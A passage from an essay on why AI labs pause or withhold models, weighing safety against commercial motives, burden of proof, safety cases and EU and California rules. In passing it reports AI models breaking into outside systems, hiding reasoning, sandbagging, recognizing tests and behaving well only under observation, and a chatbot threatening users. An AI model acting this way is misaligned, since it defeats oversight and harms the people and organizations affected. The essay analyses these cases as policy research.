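By that standard, even a short pause can be useful. OpenAI had specific tasks, such as isolating its training systems and extending its monitoring, and could do much of that work in weeks. In the earlier inequality, r could be fairly high for the risk of another escape, even though researchers had no new theory of alignment. The pause shows that a lab can use time well while alignment is unsolved, at least against dangers that better engineering can reduce.

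Toner's standard is harder to apply to the large run, because OpenAI decided for itself what evidence was enough and restarted before it had published the details. Freedman expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a lab. Astra is better able to hide its reasoning, which makes verification harder.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused even though they had close rivals and were preparing to sell shares to the public. That fits the earlier estimate that competition is a weak argument against a delay of a few weeks. But Anthropic could have made OpenAI's decision easier by announcing its own pause sooner. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was pausing some work on Astra, and on August 18 that its largest run was on hold. Anthropic did not disclose its pause until the end of August. Unless Anthropic told it privately,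 OpenAI was holding back without knowing that its main rival had also stopped some training.

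## Telling safety motives from commercial ones

A lab that says it is delaying a model for safety may have other reasons to wait. The model may be disappointing, or the lab may lack the computing power to run it for millions of customers. Lawyers may fear lawsuits, and managers may fear for the company's reputation. Some people at the lab may hope that calling a model too dangerous to sell will make people want it. These motives often mix, and the people making the decision may not know which one was decisive.

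The motive matters because it helps predict a lab's next decision. A lab that waited because it was short of chips will probably go ahead with its next model once it has enough, however dangerous that model is.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can't read managers' minds, but they can ask five questions about what a lab did:

- Did the lab say in advance what would have to change before it released the model? If not, it can pick a condition afterward that it has already met.
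- Did waiting cost the lab anything?
- Did the lab release the model once it had met its condition, and not earlier?
- Do emails, minutes and sworn testimony agree with what the lab told the public?
- Did the lab behave the same way when caution became expensive?

A lab's motives are usually clearest from what it does when caution would cost it money, because safety and profit then favor different choices. A lab can do well on the other questions only because caution happens to suit its business.

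### Costly signals

Political scientists have a similar problem with governments, which often say they want peace whether or not they do. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people can't credibly reveal private information if others think they have a reason to lie about it. To be believed, they may have to do something that a liar would be unwilling to do.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They wrote it for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down or break their word. They describe four kinds:

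| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public promise | A commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Sustained checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender may recover some of it | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

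Anthropic constrained itself when it promised to hold back models without adequate safeguards, and it drew criticism when it dropped the promise in February 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the company as shedding the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Anthropic evidently thought it could withstand such criticism, so the promise had constrained it only weakly.

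Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an observer's mind. Suppose you think a lab is as likely to be safety-minded as purely commercial, so the odds are 1 to 1. You then multiply those odds by

P(signal if the lab is safety-minded) / P(signal if it is commercial).

Suppose you think a lab is equally likely to be safety-minded or commercial, and then it delays a model. If a safety-minded lab would delay in 60% of similar situations and a commercial one in 20%, a delay is three times as likely from a safety-minded lab. The odds that this lab is safety-minded therefore rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. If both kinds of lab would delay in 60% of such situations, the chance stays at 50%.

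A lab's decision to delay a model is stronger evidence of a safety motive when the delay hurts its business, because that deters commercially motivated labs more than safety-minded ones. If a delay does no such harm, or brings free publicity, a commercial lab is about as likely to choose it as a safety-minded one, so it reveals little about the lab's motive.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

*Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot as an example of a costly signal. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

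The CSET researchers counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that the delay showed Anthropic did not want to join the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

Altman was unhappy with a paper that Toner, an OpenAI director, had co-written. In *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, Al-Sibai summarizes a New York Times report on an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work.

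The New Yorker later reported that Altman had tried to get Toner off the board and had misrepresented some directors as agreeing with him. According to The Decoder, he called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. His objection is somewhat reasonable, since most companies would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor at their expense. But he was objecting to the damage to OpenAI, which has no bearing on whether the researchers had interpreted Anthropic's decision correctly.

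There is a fairly good case that Anthropic held back its model for safety reasons. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in Time magazine, describes a startup of roughly 50 people who were in awe of the model they had built. Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he feared setting off a race. Perrigo estimates that holding it back cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", and in 2026 he was still calling it "very commercially expensive". According to NDTV, he said on a podcast that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

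However, much of this cost became clear only afterward. A sacrifice is evidence of a company's intentions only to the extent that the company expected the cost, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be worth billions. Even in November, the highest guess in OpenAI's betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Anthropic also gained by waiting. Perrigo found that the delay led many people who worry about AI safety to trust Amodei more, which presumably helped the young company hire them.

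Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a condition for release in advance. In March 2023 it said it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This fits the worry about a race, since releasing Claude could no longer start one. But FTX, a cryptocurrency firm that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, had gone bankrupt in November 2022, the same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By early 2023 Anthropic had both a new reason to want revenue and a rival's release to cite as justification, so the release of Claude is weaker evidence about its motives than the delay.

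Anthropic did not keep waiting for others to go first, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. This disappointed people who had understood that the company would only release the second-best model. The race that Amodei had feared was well under way by then, so the release didn't quite contradict his restraint in 2022, but it does suggest that his restraint depended on a situation that lasted only a few months.

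Safety still seems the best explanation for the original decision to withhold the chatbot. A purely commercial startup with a better chatbot than anyone else's would rarely fail to release it, even if it underestimated the market. Amodei thinks the decision "probably" gained the world a few months.

### Google's chatbot

Google had a chatbot even earlier. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer there, built Meena, which Google described in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer design behind most modern language models, joined the project. The team then gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

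The team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, quotes a former product manager who said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had published those principles in 2018. De Freitas and Shazeer quit in late 2021, although the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after an engineer's conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

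So far, Google seems to have followed its principles even though it lost two valuable researchers as a result. But Fox Business also reports that executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. After ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, answered that it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. He also raised a technical objection in a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), saying that the models still generated false information, which might include a claim that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal.

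Google's caution about releasing a chatbot around 2021 is weak evidence about its motives, because a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Google already dominated search, it had no rival chatbot to fear, and a bad answer could make people trust its main product less.

In December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a republished Bloomberg investigation, describes a meeting that month at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness in several areas, and Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough for a launch, though the company would normally have wanted 99.

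In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard, the chatbot Google had built partly on LaMDA, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. In March some of Gennai's staff said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited "experimental" launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterward.

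Google relaxed its fairness standard for Bard when waiting became expensive, and by these accounts the product had not improved enough to meet the old one. This suggests that Google had followed its principles mainly because they coincided with its business interests. Lowering the standard would have been reasonable if it had been too strict, however, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Engineers also still had to reach 100 percent on child safety.

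### The seven months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The launch announcement, *GPT-4* (2023), says OpenAI spent six months making the model safer and more aligned, while the safety document released with it says eight. Some or all of this time may have been ordinary product development, though people have cited it as proof of restraint.

A newly trained language model mostly continues whatever text it is given. Developers have to train it further with human feedback before it will reliably answer questions or follow instructions. This further training makes the model both more useful and less harmful, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months even if it had cared only about sales. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers,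 which customers also want.

Some of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was clearly for safety. The company hired experts to look for dangerous abilities, and they found, for example, that the model could sometimes save several hours of research on dangerous substances. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) prints answers from an early version beside those of the released one. When a user asked for jokes for a roast of a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, the early version mocked his religion and disability, while the released version declined to write offensive jokes and offered light-hearted ones.

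Altman had also set a condition before the launch, which The Decoder reported under the title *GPT-4 only launches when it is safe and responsible*. That condition is too vague for anyone outside the company to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a more specific test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not. But ARC had only earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI did not let it train them further. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for ARC to test the final version and do its own training on it, although the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says a reliable judgment would require both.

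Accounts from inside OpenAI don't show consistent caution either. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the reporter Keach Hagey.

*Decoding Intentions* concluded that GPT-4's safety document impressed researchers but did less to convince others of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI probably spent longer on GPT-4's safety than a careless company would have, but outsiders can't tell whether this added weeks or months to the schedule.

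### Two delays in 2025

In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. He wrote on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June because, Altman said then, its researchers had done something unexpected and amazing. On the day of the July announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, so some people suspected that OpenAI had delayed its own model to improve it and avoid embarrassment.

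OpenAI released the model on August 5 as gpt-oss. It also published tests in which its researchers had deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even that version fell short of the company's High level. The tests are consistent with Altman's explanation for the delay, which also fits the decision well because publishing weights is irreversible. But the delay lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI could have been improving the model's performance at the same time, so a company with either a safety or a commercial motive might have acted this way.

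The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, to the fall or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A lab can evidently hold back an expensive model for months for purely commercial reasons. Meta did not present the delay as a safety measure, but if it had, the public would have had little evidence besides leaks to contradict that claim.

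### Mythos Preview and the charge of publicity

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, skeptics suggested that the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone or wanted attention.

The shortage of computing power may have played a part in the first nine weeks, since a small group of partners uses far less than the public would. But Anthropic also offered those partners up to $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at $125 per million (a token is a word or part of one). A company worried mainly about a lack of chips would be unlikely to offer that much. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it kept the restrictions on hacking, which save very little computing power because the rest of the model is still on sale.

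The charge that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for publicity is harder to dismiss. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in an AI newsletter, compares the model's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It says the announcement had "elements of a publicity stunt", but accepts that the caution may be justified. For the first time, Anthropic published a report, 244 pages long, on a model it was not selling. The article argues that a company with the best model has little to lose by generating publicity while it prepares a commercial version.

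A lab that was sincerely worried would also have had to tell software makers and governments about the danger, and the press would have found out. The attention is therefore about equally likely whether the motive was safety or commercial, so it is weak evidence for either. The restrictions are more informative. Anthropic had made new safeguards a condition for releasing a model like this, and it released Fable 5 only after building them. It has also kept its customers from using the full hacking skills for months after the publicity faded.

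Warnings also have commercial downsides. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Investors would be less likely to complain about the warnings if they were simply good marketing.

Anthropic probably enjoyed the attention and may have been glad to save some computing power, but the fear of cyberattacks explains the pattern of restrictions better than either of these does.

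### What OpenAI's August pause might have covered

Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for its pause in August 2026. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company's revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic's in the second quarter and that its losses had increased.

This theory has problems with timing. The disappointing quarter ended in June, before the pause began, so the pause could not have caused it. Training a future model also brings in no revenue until the company releases it. One commenter replied that investors care about the reason for a setback, because they expect incompetence to last longer than prudence. That is true, but investors could see that the weak results came before the pause.

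Avoiding legal trouble is a more plausible commercial motive. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order. A company that cared only about money would also have stopped the agents and repaired its security. The two-week pause in RL training is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's values.

Several things still point to real concern about safety. A source told Axios that the break-in changed how people at the labs think about building more capable systems safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought, though his account is secondhand because he doesn't work at OpenAI. OpenAI also held back its largest run to get more evidence of alignment, which it didn't need just to prevent another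 lawsuit.

OpenAI never said how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider can't confirm that it would have kept waiting if its tests of Astra had gone badly.

### How often culture made the difference

Twenty-three cases from 2019 to late 2026 give a rough idea of how often a lab's culture leads it to hold back. They include pauses in training and trained models that a company withheld, restricted or suspended for more than a day, but not products that companies withdrew because users found them faulty.

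"Culture" here means that people chose restraint that no rule or outside body required and that commercial interests don't easily explain. "Outside force" covers government orders and also accidents that had already affected other organizations, since almost any company would have had to respond to those.

| Main reason | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | GPT-2; Claude in 2022; Mythos Preview; OpenAI's long-running model; OpenAI's largest RL run | 5 |
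| Written rule | The pause in some Astra work; the limits on Astra's cyber features | 2 |
| Commerce | Meena and LaMDA; Behemoth | 2 |
| Outside force | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026; GPT-5.6; OpenAI's two-week RL pause; Anthropic's training pause | 4 |
| Undetermined | DALL·E 2; Imagen; GPT-4; Voicebox; Voice Engine; VALL-E 2; gpt-oss; Anthropic's Models 1 and 2; the GLM-5.3 weights; OpenAI's September 2026 pause | 10 |

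Culture was the main reason in 5 of the 23 cases, or about 22%. If it also explained every undetermined case, the share would be about 65%. The true figure for this group probably lies between the two, and the wide range reflects how little labs reveal about their decisions.

Some of the classifications are debatable. GPT-2 is the weakest of the five cases attributed to culture, because OpenAI gave up little by holding the model back and doing so made the model famous. The Astra decisions followed a written rule, but OpenAI's staff wrote it and chose to apply it before they were sure the model had crossed the threshold, so culture contributed to those decisions too.

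Anthropic had some choice even in the June 2026 withdrawal. The US government's order barred only people who were not US nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but Anthropic suspended access for everyone in response. The withdrawal still counts as forced from outside, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier and had shown no sign of wanting to withdraw it.

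In many cases the motive can't be determined because caution did the company little commercial harm. The companies that restricted voice cloning had little business to lose, and the waiting list for DALL·E 2 would also have suited a company that was short of computing power. In other cases the public knows too little to judge the motive. Mowshowitz notes that, besides Model 2, Anthropic has a Model 1 that it doesn't plan to release widely. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, so Anthropic may have had no use for a second product like it.

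The 23 cases make safety look like a more common motive than it is, because they are not a random sample. Companies like to announce restraint that makes them look responsible and to describe it as a safety measure, but they have less reason to announce that a model was disappointing.

Gaps in the public record can also make a lab look less cautious than it is. If managers drop a project because an engineer is worried about it, nobody outside the company may ever hear of it, and a lab with a very good safety culture might do this often. Anthropic revealed its training pause only when it was ready to resume, and another company might never have mentioned it.

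The count also leaves out cases where companies could have held back and didn't. They launched ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, the flattering update of April 2025 and Bard despite staff doubts, or after a hurried review or none at all. Nobody knows how many similar launches drew no press coverage or lawsuit, so we can't use the 22% to estimate how likely a lab is to stop the next time its staff are worried.

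## Who must prove what before a model goes ahead

When a lab's staff are worried about a model but can't prove that it is dangerous, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. The burden determines which side must produce evidence, and therefore what happens when evidence is lacking. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant goes free if neither side proves anything.

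The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how much evidence is enough. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who sues for damages also has the burden of proof, but usually only has to show that their claim is more likely true than false.

A lab could accept the burden of proving its models safe and still be reckless if it set a very low standard of proof. If "proved safe" meant "more likely safe than not", the lab could release a model with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab that releases every model unless somebody shows it to be dangerous could be much more careful, if reasonable suspicion were enough for it to hold a model back.

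In the original example, where the lab has no rivals, the earlier inequality suggests that it should hold its model back if the chance of a catastrophic flaw is above 1%. A lab that knew this chance could compare it with 1% and would not need a burden of proof, but its staff may only be able to say that it is between 0.5% and 2%. In that case, the lab holds the model if those who want to release it must show that the chance is below 1%, and goes ahead if those who want to hold it must show that the chance is above 1%.

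### Conservative bias

Most companies sell a product unless someone finds a good reason not to. In a lab that works this way, a worried engineer has to make the case against a launch. If the lab instead holds back every model until someone has shown that it is safe, the product manager has to make the case for the launch.

Suppose a lab tests 20 models. The tests show that two are dangerous and six are safe, but are inconclusive for the other 12. The lab would release 18 models if it required proof of danger to hold one back, but only six if it required proof of safety to release one. Better tests would give fewer inconclusive results, so the choice of rule would matter less.

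The nuclear industry chose to hold off on an action unless it is shown to be safe. The NRC calls this a "conservative bias" in its description of a healthy safety culture. It says people should prefer prudent choices to "those that are simply allowable", and should have to show that an action is safe before proceeding, rather than that it is unsafe before stopping. For example, executives should make clear that they expect operators to shut down a reactor when its condition is uncertain, even if nobody has found a fault. Managers should use cautious assumptions when deciding whether unscheduled work is safe, and nobody should rationalize an assumption to get a task finished. The licensed operators on shift have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition.

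A lab can copy much of this, but when it stops a training run, it has nothing comparable to a reactor's design limits to check before resuming. Nuclear operators know those limits, so they can tell when it is safe to restart.

### Why both proofs are difficult

It is hard to prove that a model is dangerous before it has done any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that testers may have to ask a model to do dangerous things, such as parts of developing a weapon. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A worried employee may need computing power and colleagues' time to investigate, and the managers who want to launch may control both.

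It is also hard to prove that a model is safe, because the proof has to cover uses nobody has thought of. Researchers have got around models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In one study, models trained to sound warm made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

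Simple statistics show how much a clean test record can prove. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a lab can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

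A rate of 0.1% may still be far too high. A model that does a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 of them. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the lab would need about 3 million tests without a failure. If the model failed one of the original 3,000, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose the model recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 300 tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

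Rare misbehavior would take many runs to find even with perfectly realistic tests. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one in 47,000 of the runs that accidentally had internet access. A lab would need about 141,000 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. A lab can't count failures that are irreversible catastrophes, so it has to count lesser kinds of misbehavior and judge how closely they are related to the catastrophe.

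### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem, which the first edition of the survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it, for example if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

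The survey itself illustrated the problem. After the experts finished writing, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The survey's chair had to add a note warning readers that AI had gained abilities since the experts wrote their assessments.

Waiting helps only if the evidence improves in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests. A lab that postpones a decision until it has strong evidence may therefore know less about its next model than it did about its last one. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview, which had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's tests.

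The dilemma is less severe for a lab than for a government. The 2026 edition warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, and major laws usually take years to pass. A lab can stop a training run today and restart it in two weeks if the worry proves unfounded. It loses some time and money, but it isn't stuck with a bad rule. A lab therefore has less reason than a legislature to insist on strong evidence before it acts.

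### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

People who oppose a restriction often ask for more evidence first. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful AI models, arguing that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an early version of the bill called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous abilities. A later version called only for a risk assessment and reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

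Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands for proof can be a way to delay action. They invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter that members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, who once led research at British American Tobacco and later turned against the company's methods: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

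The resemblance between SB 1047's critics and the tobacco companies doesn't show that the critics were wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes does not exist yet, and some earlier fears, such as those about GPT-2, turned out to be exaggerated.

The argument is stronger about who controls the evidence. After Bing's chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If critics have to prove that a product is dangerous, a company may benefit from not investigating. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions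 before it broke apart in 1986, but by the calculation above, nine successes rule out only failure rates higher than about 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or pay for an outside risk assessment. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation would produce the missing evidence. Some critics fear that such rules would lead to stricter ones. The researchers answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

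Managers can apply the same idea inside a lab. Someone who honestly wants more evidence should be able to say what result would change their mind and who could obtain it. This also applies to employees who want to hold a model back, since they too can keep asking for one more test.

Another common reason for giving developers the burden of proof is that they control the evidence. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. In a dissenting opinion, Judge Weeramantry argued that when a threat may be irreversible, the burden should shift to the party causing it, because that party may have most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies his reasoning to AI developers, arguing that they should fully understand the dangers of their products before selling them.

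### Rules between the two extremes

A lab doesn't have to choose between releasing every model with inconclusive tests and holding all of them. Several rules lie between these extremes:

| Rule | What happens if the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Go unless shown dangerous | The lab releases the model |
| If-then commitment | The lab keeps its existing safeguards, unless doubt counts as a trigger |
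| Acting on "cannot rule out" | The lab adds the safeguards it would need if the danger were real |
| Safety case | The lab holds the model, or limits it to uses for which it has a good argument |
| Hold unless shown safe | The lab holds the model |

An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain measures if a model reaches a defined level of ability. For example, a lab might promise to add monitoring and stronger security if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Most safety frameworks contain such commitments. With them, a lab can go ahead while its models are weak, and its managers don't have to agree in advance on when the danger will arrive.

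Critics object that the lab can carry on until somebody shows the model has reached the threshold. *Taking control* (2023) argues that policies based on tests for dangerous abilities put the burden of proof on the wrong side. It proposes that governments prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has shown it is safe. But it admits that AI experts don't know how to show this, so for now the proposal would amount to a ban on such development, which some of its supporters would welcome.

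A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Companies in six British industries already use them. *Safety Cases* groups the possible arguments about AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't cause one even if it could. The fourth kind, called deference, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that people have reason to trust. As models become more capable, developers have to rely less on inability and more on the other three.

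A safety case makes it easier to see which claims the conclusion depends on. If an argument has five independent steps that must all be right, and the lab is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 95% sure of the whole argument. Adding independent safeguards increases confidence, because an attack has to get past all of them. If each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. A good safety case would therefore rely on several safeguards that don't share a weakness, rather than on a long chain of reasoning.

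*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers sketch a safety case while they are planning a training run and update it after release. It also recommends that they promise not to deploy future generations of models until the case has passed an internal review. A lab that makes this promise accepts the burden of proof, but it still decides for itself whether it has met the standard.

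### The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, although it had not found that the model needed them. The company's safety framework at the time had levels of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had used ASL-2. The framework required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

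Anthropic began preparing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections after testing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below the threshold for requiring them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to get closer. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on several of these tests, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was still studying whether Opus 4 required it.

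The new safeguards included classifiers that screened requests and answers and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around them. It also added security measures against theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. The limit made it hard to steal a file as large as a model without someone noticing.

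Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a precautionary step, and said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model needed one. But in its summary of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the higher standard was mandatory unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Read literally, this rule seems to have required ASL-3 for Opus 4. In that case, Anthropic was following a rule that already put the burden of proof on the developer, and the people who wrote the rule deserve much of the credit for the caution.

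The decision also had relatively minor drawbacks. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests, but Anthropic could still sell the model, and it could remove the safeguards later if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic did not treat every doubt as a reason for the strictest measures. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and it did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and was not close to the threshold.

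Other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI reasoned the same way in its August 2026 finding on Astra, but the stakes were higher because its framework called for a halt to development instead of extra filters.

### What Europe and California demand

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Before selling such a model in the EU, a company that has signed the code must identify the model's systemic risks (roughly, those that could cause large-scale harm), analyze each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

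The company must set the criteria for an acceptable risk in advance. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it also commits to base its decisions about developing, selling and using the model on whether the risk meets those criteria. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the company must include a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for ways people may get around its safeguards. Poor evidence should therefore count against a release, which puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. The code also refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk.

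The developer writes the criteria itself, so it chooses the standard. The code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the act, and following the code isn't conclusive evidence that they do. The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

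California requires less proof. Newsom signed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which had discussed the evidence dilemma. Its main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

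None of these duties requires a developer to show that a model is safe. A company could adopt a framework with a weak standard, follow it, report a considerable risk and release the model anyway. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In an enforcement case, the state would generally have to prove that the company had broken the rules.

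SB 53 is therefore mostly process regulation, as Casper and colleagues recommended, while the EU code also calls for developers to justify their decision to go ahead. Neither requires a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model. Both can still strengthen a worried employee's position. If managers weaken the company's framework, the EU code requires them to record how and why, and to give the new version to the EU's AI Office. In California, a large developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

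### Can anything new be proved safe?

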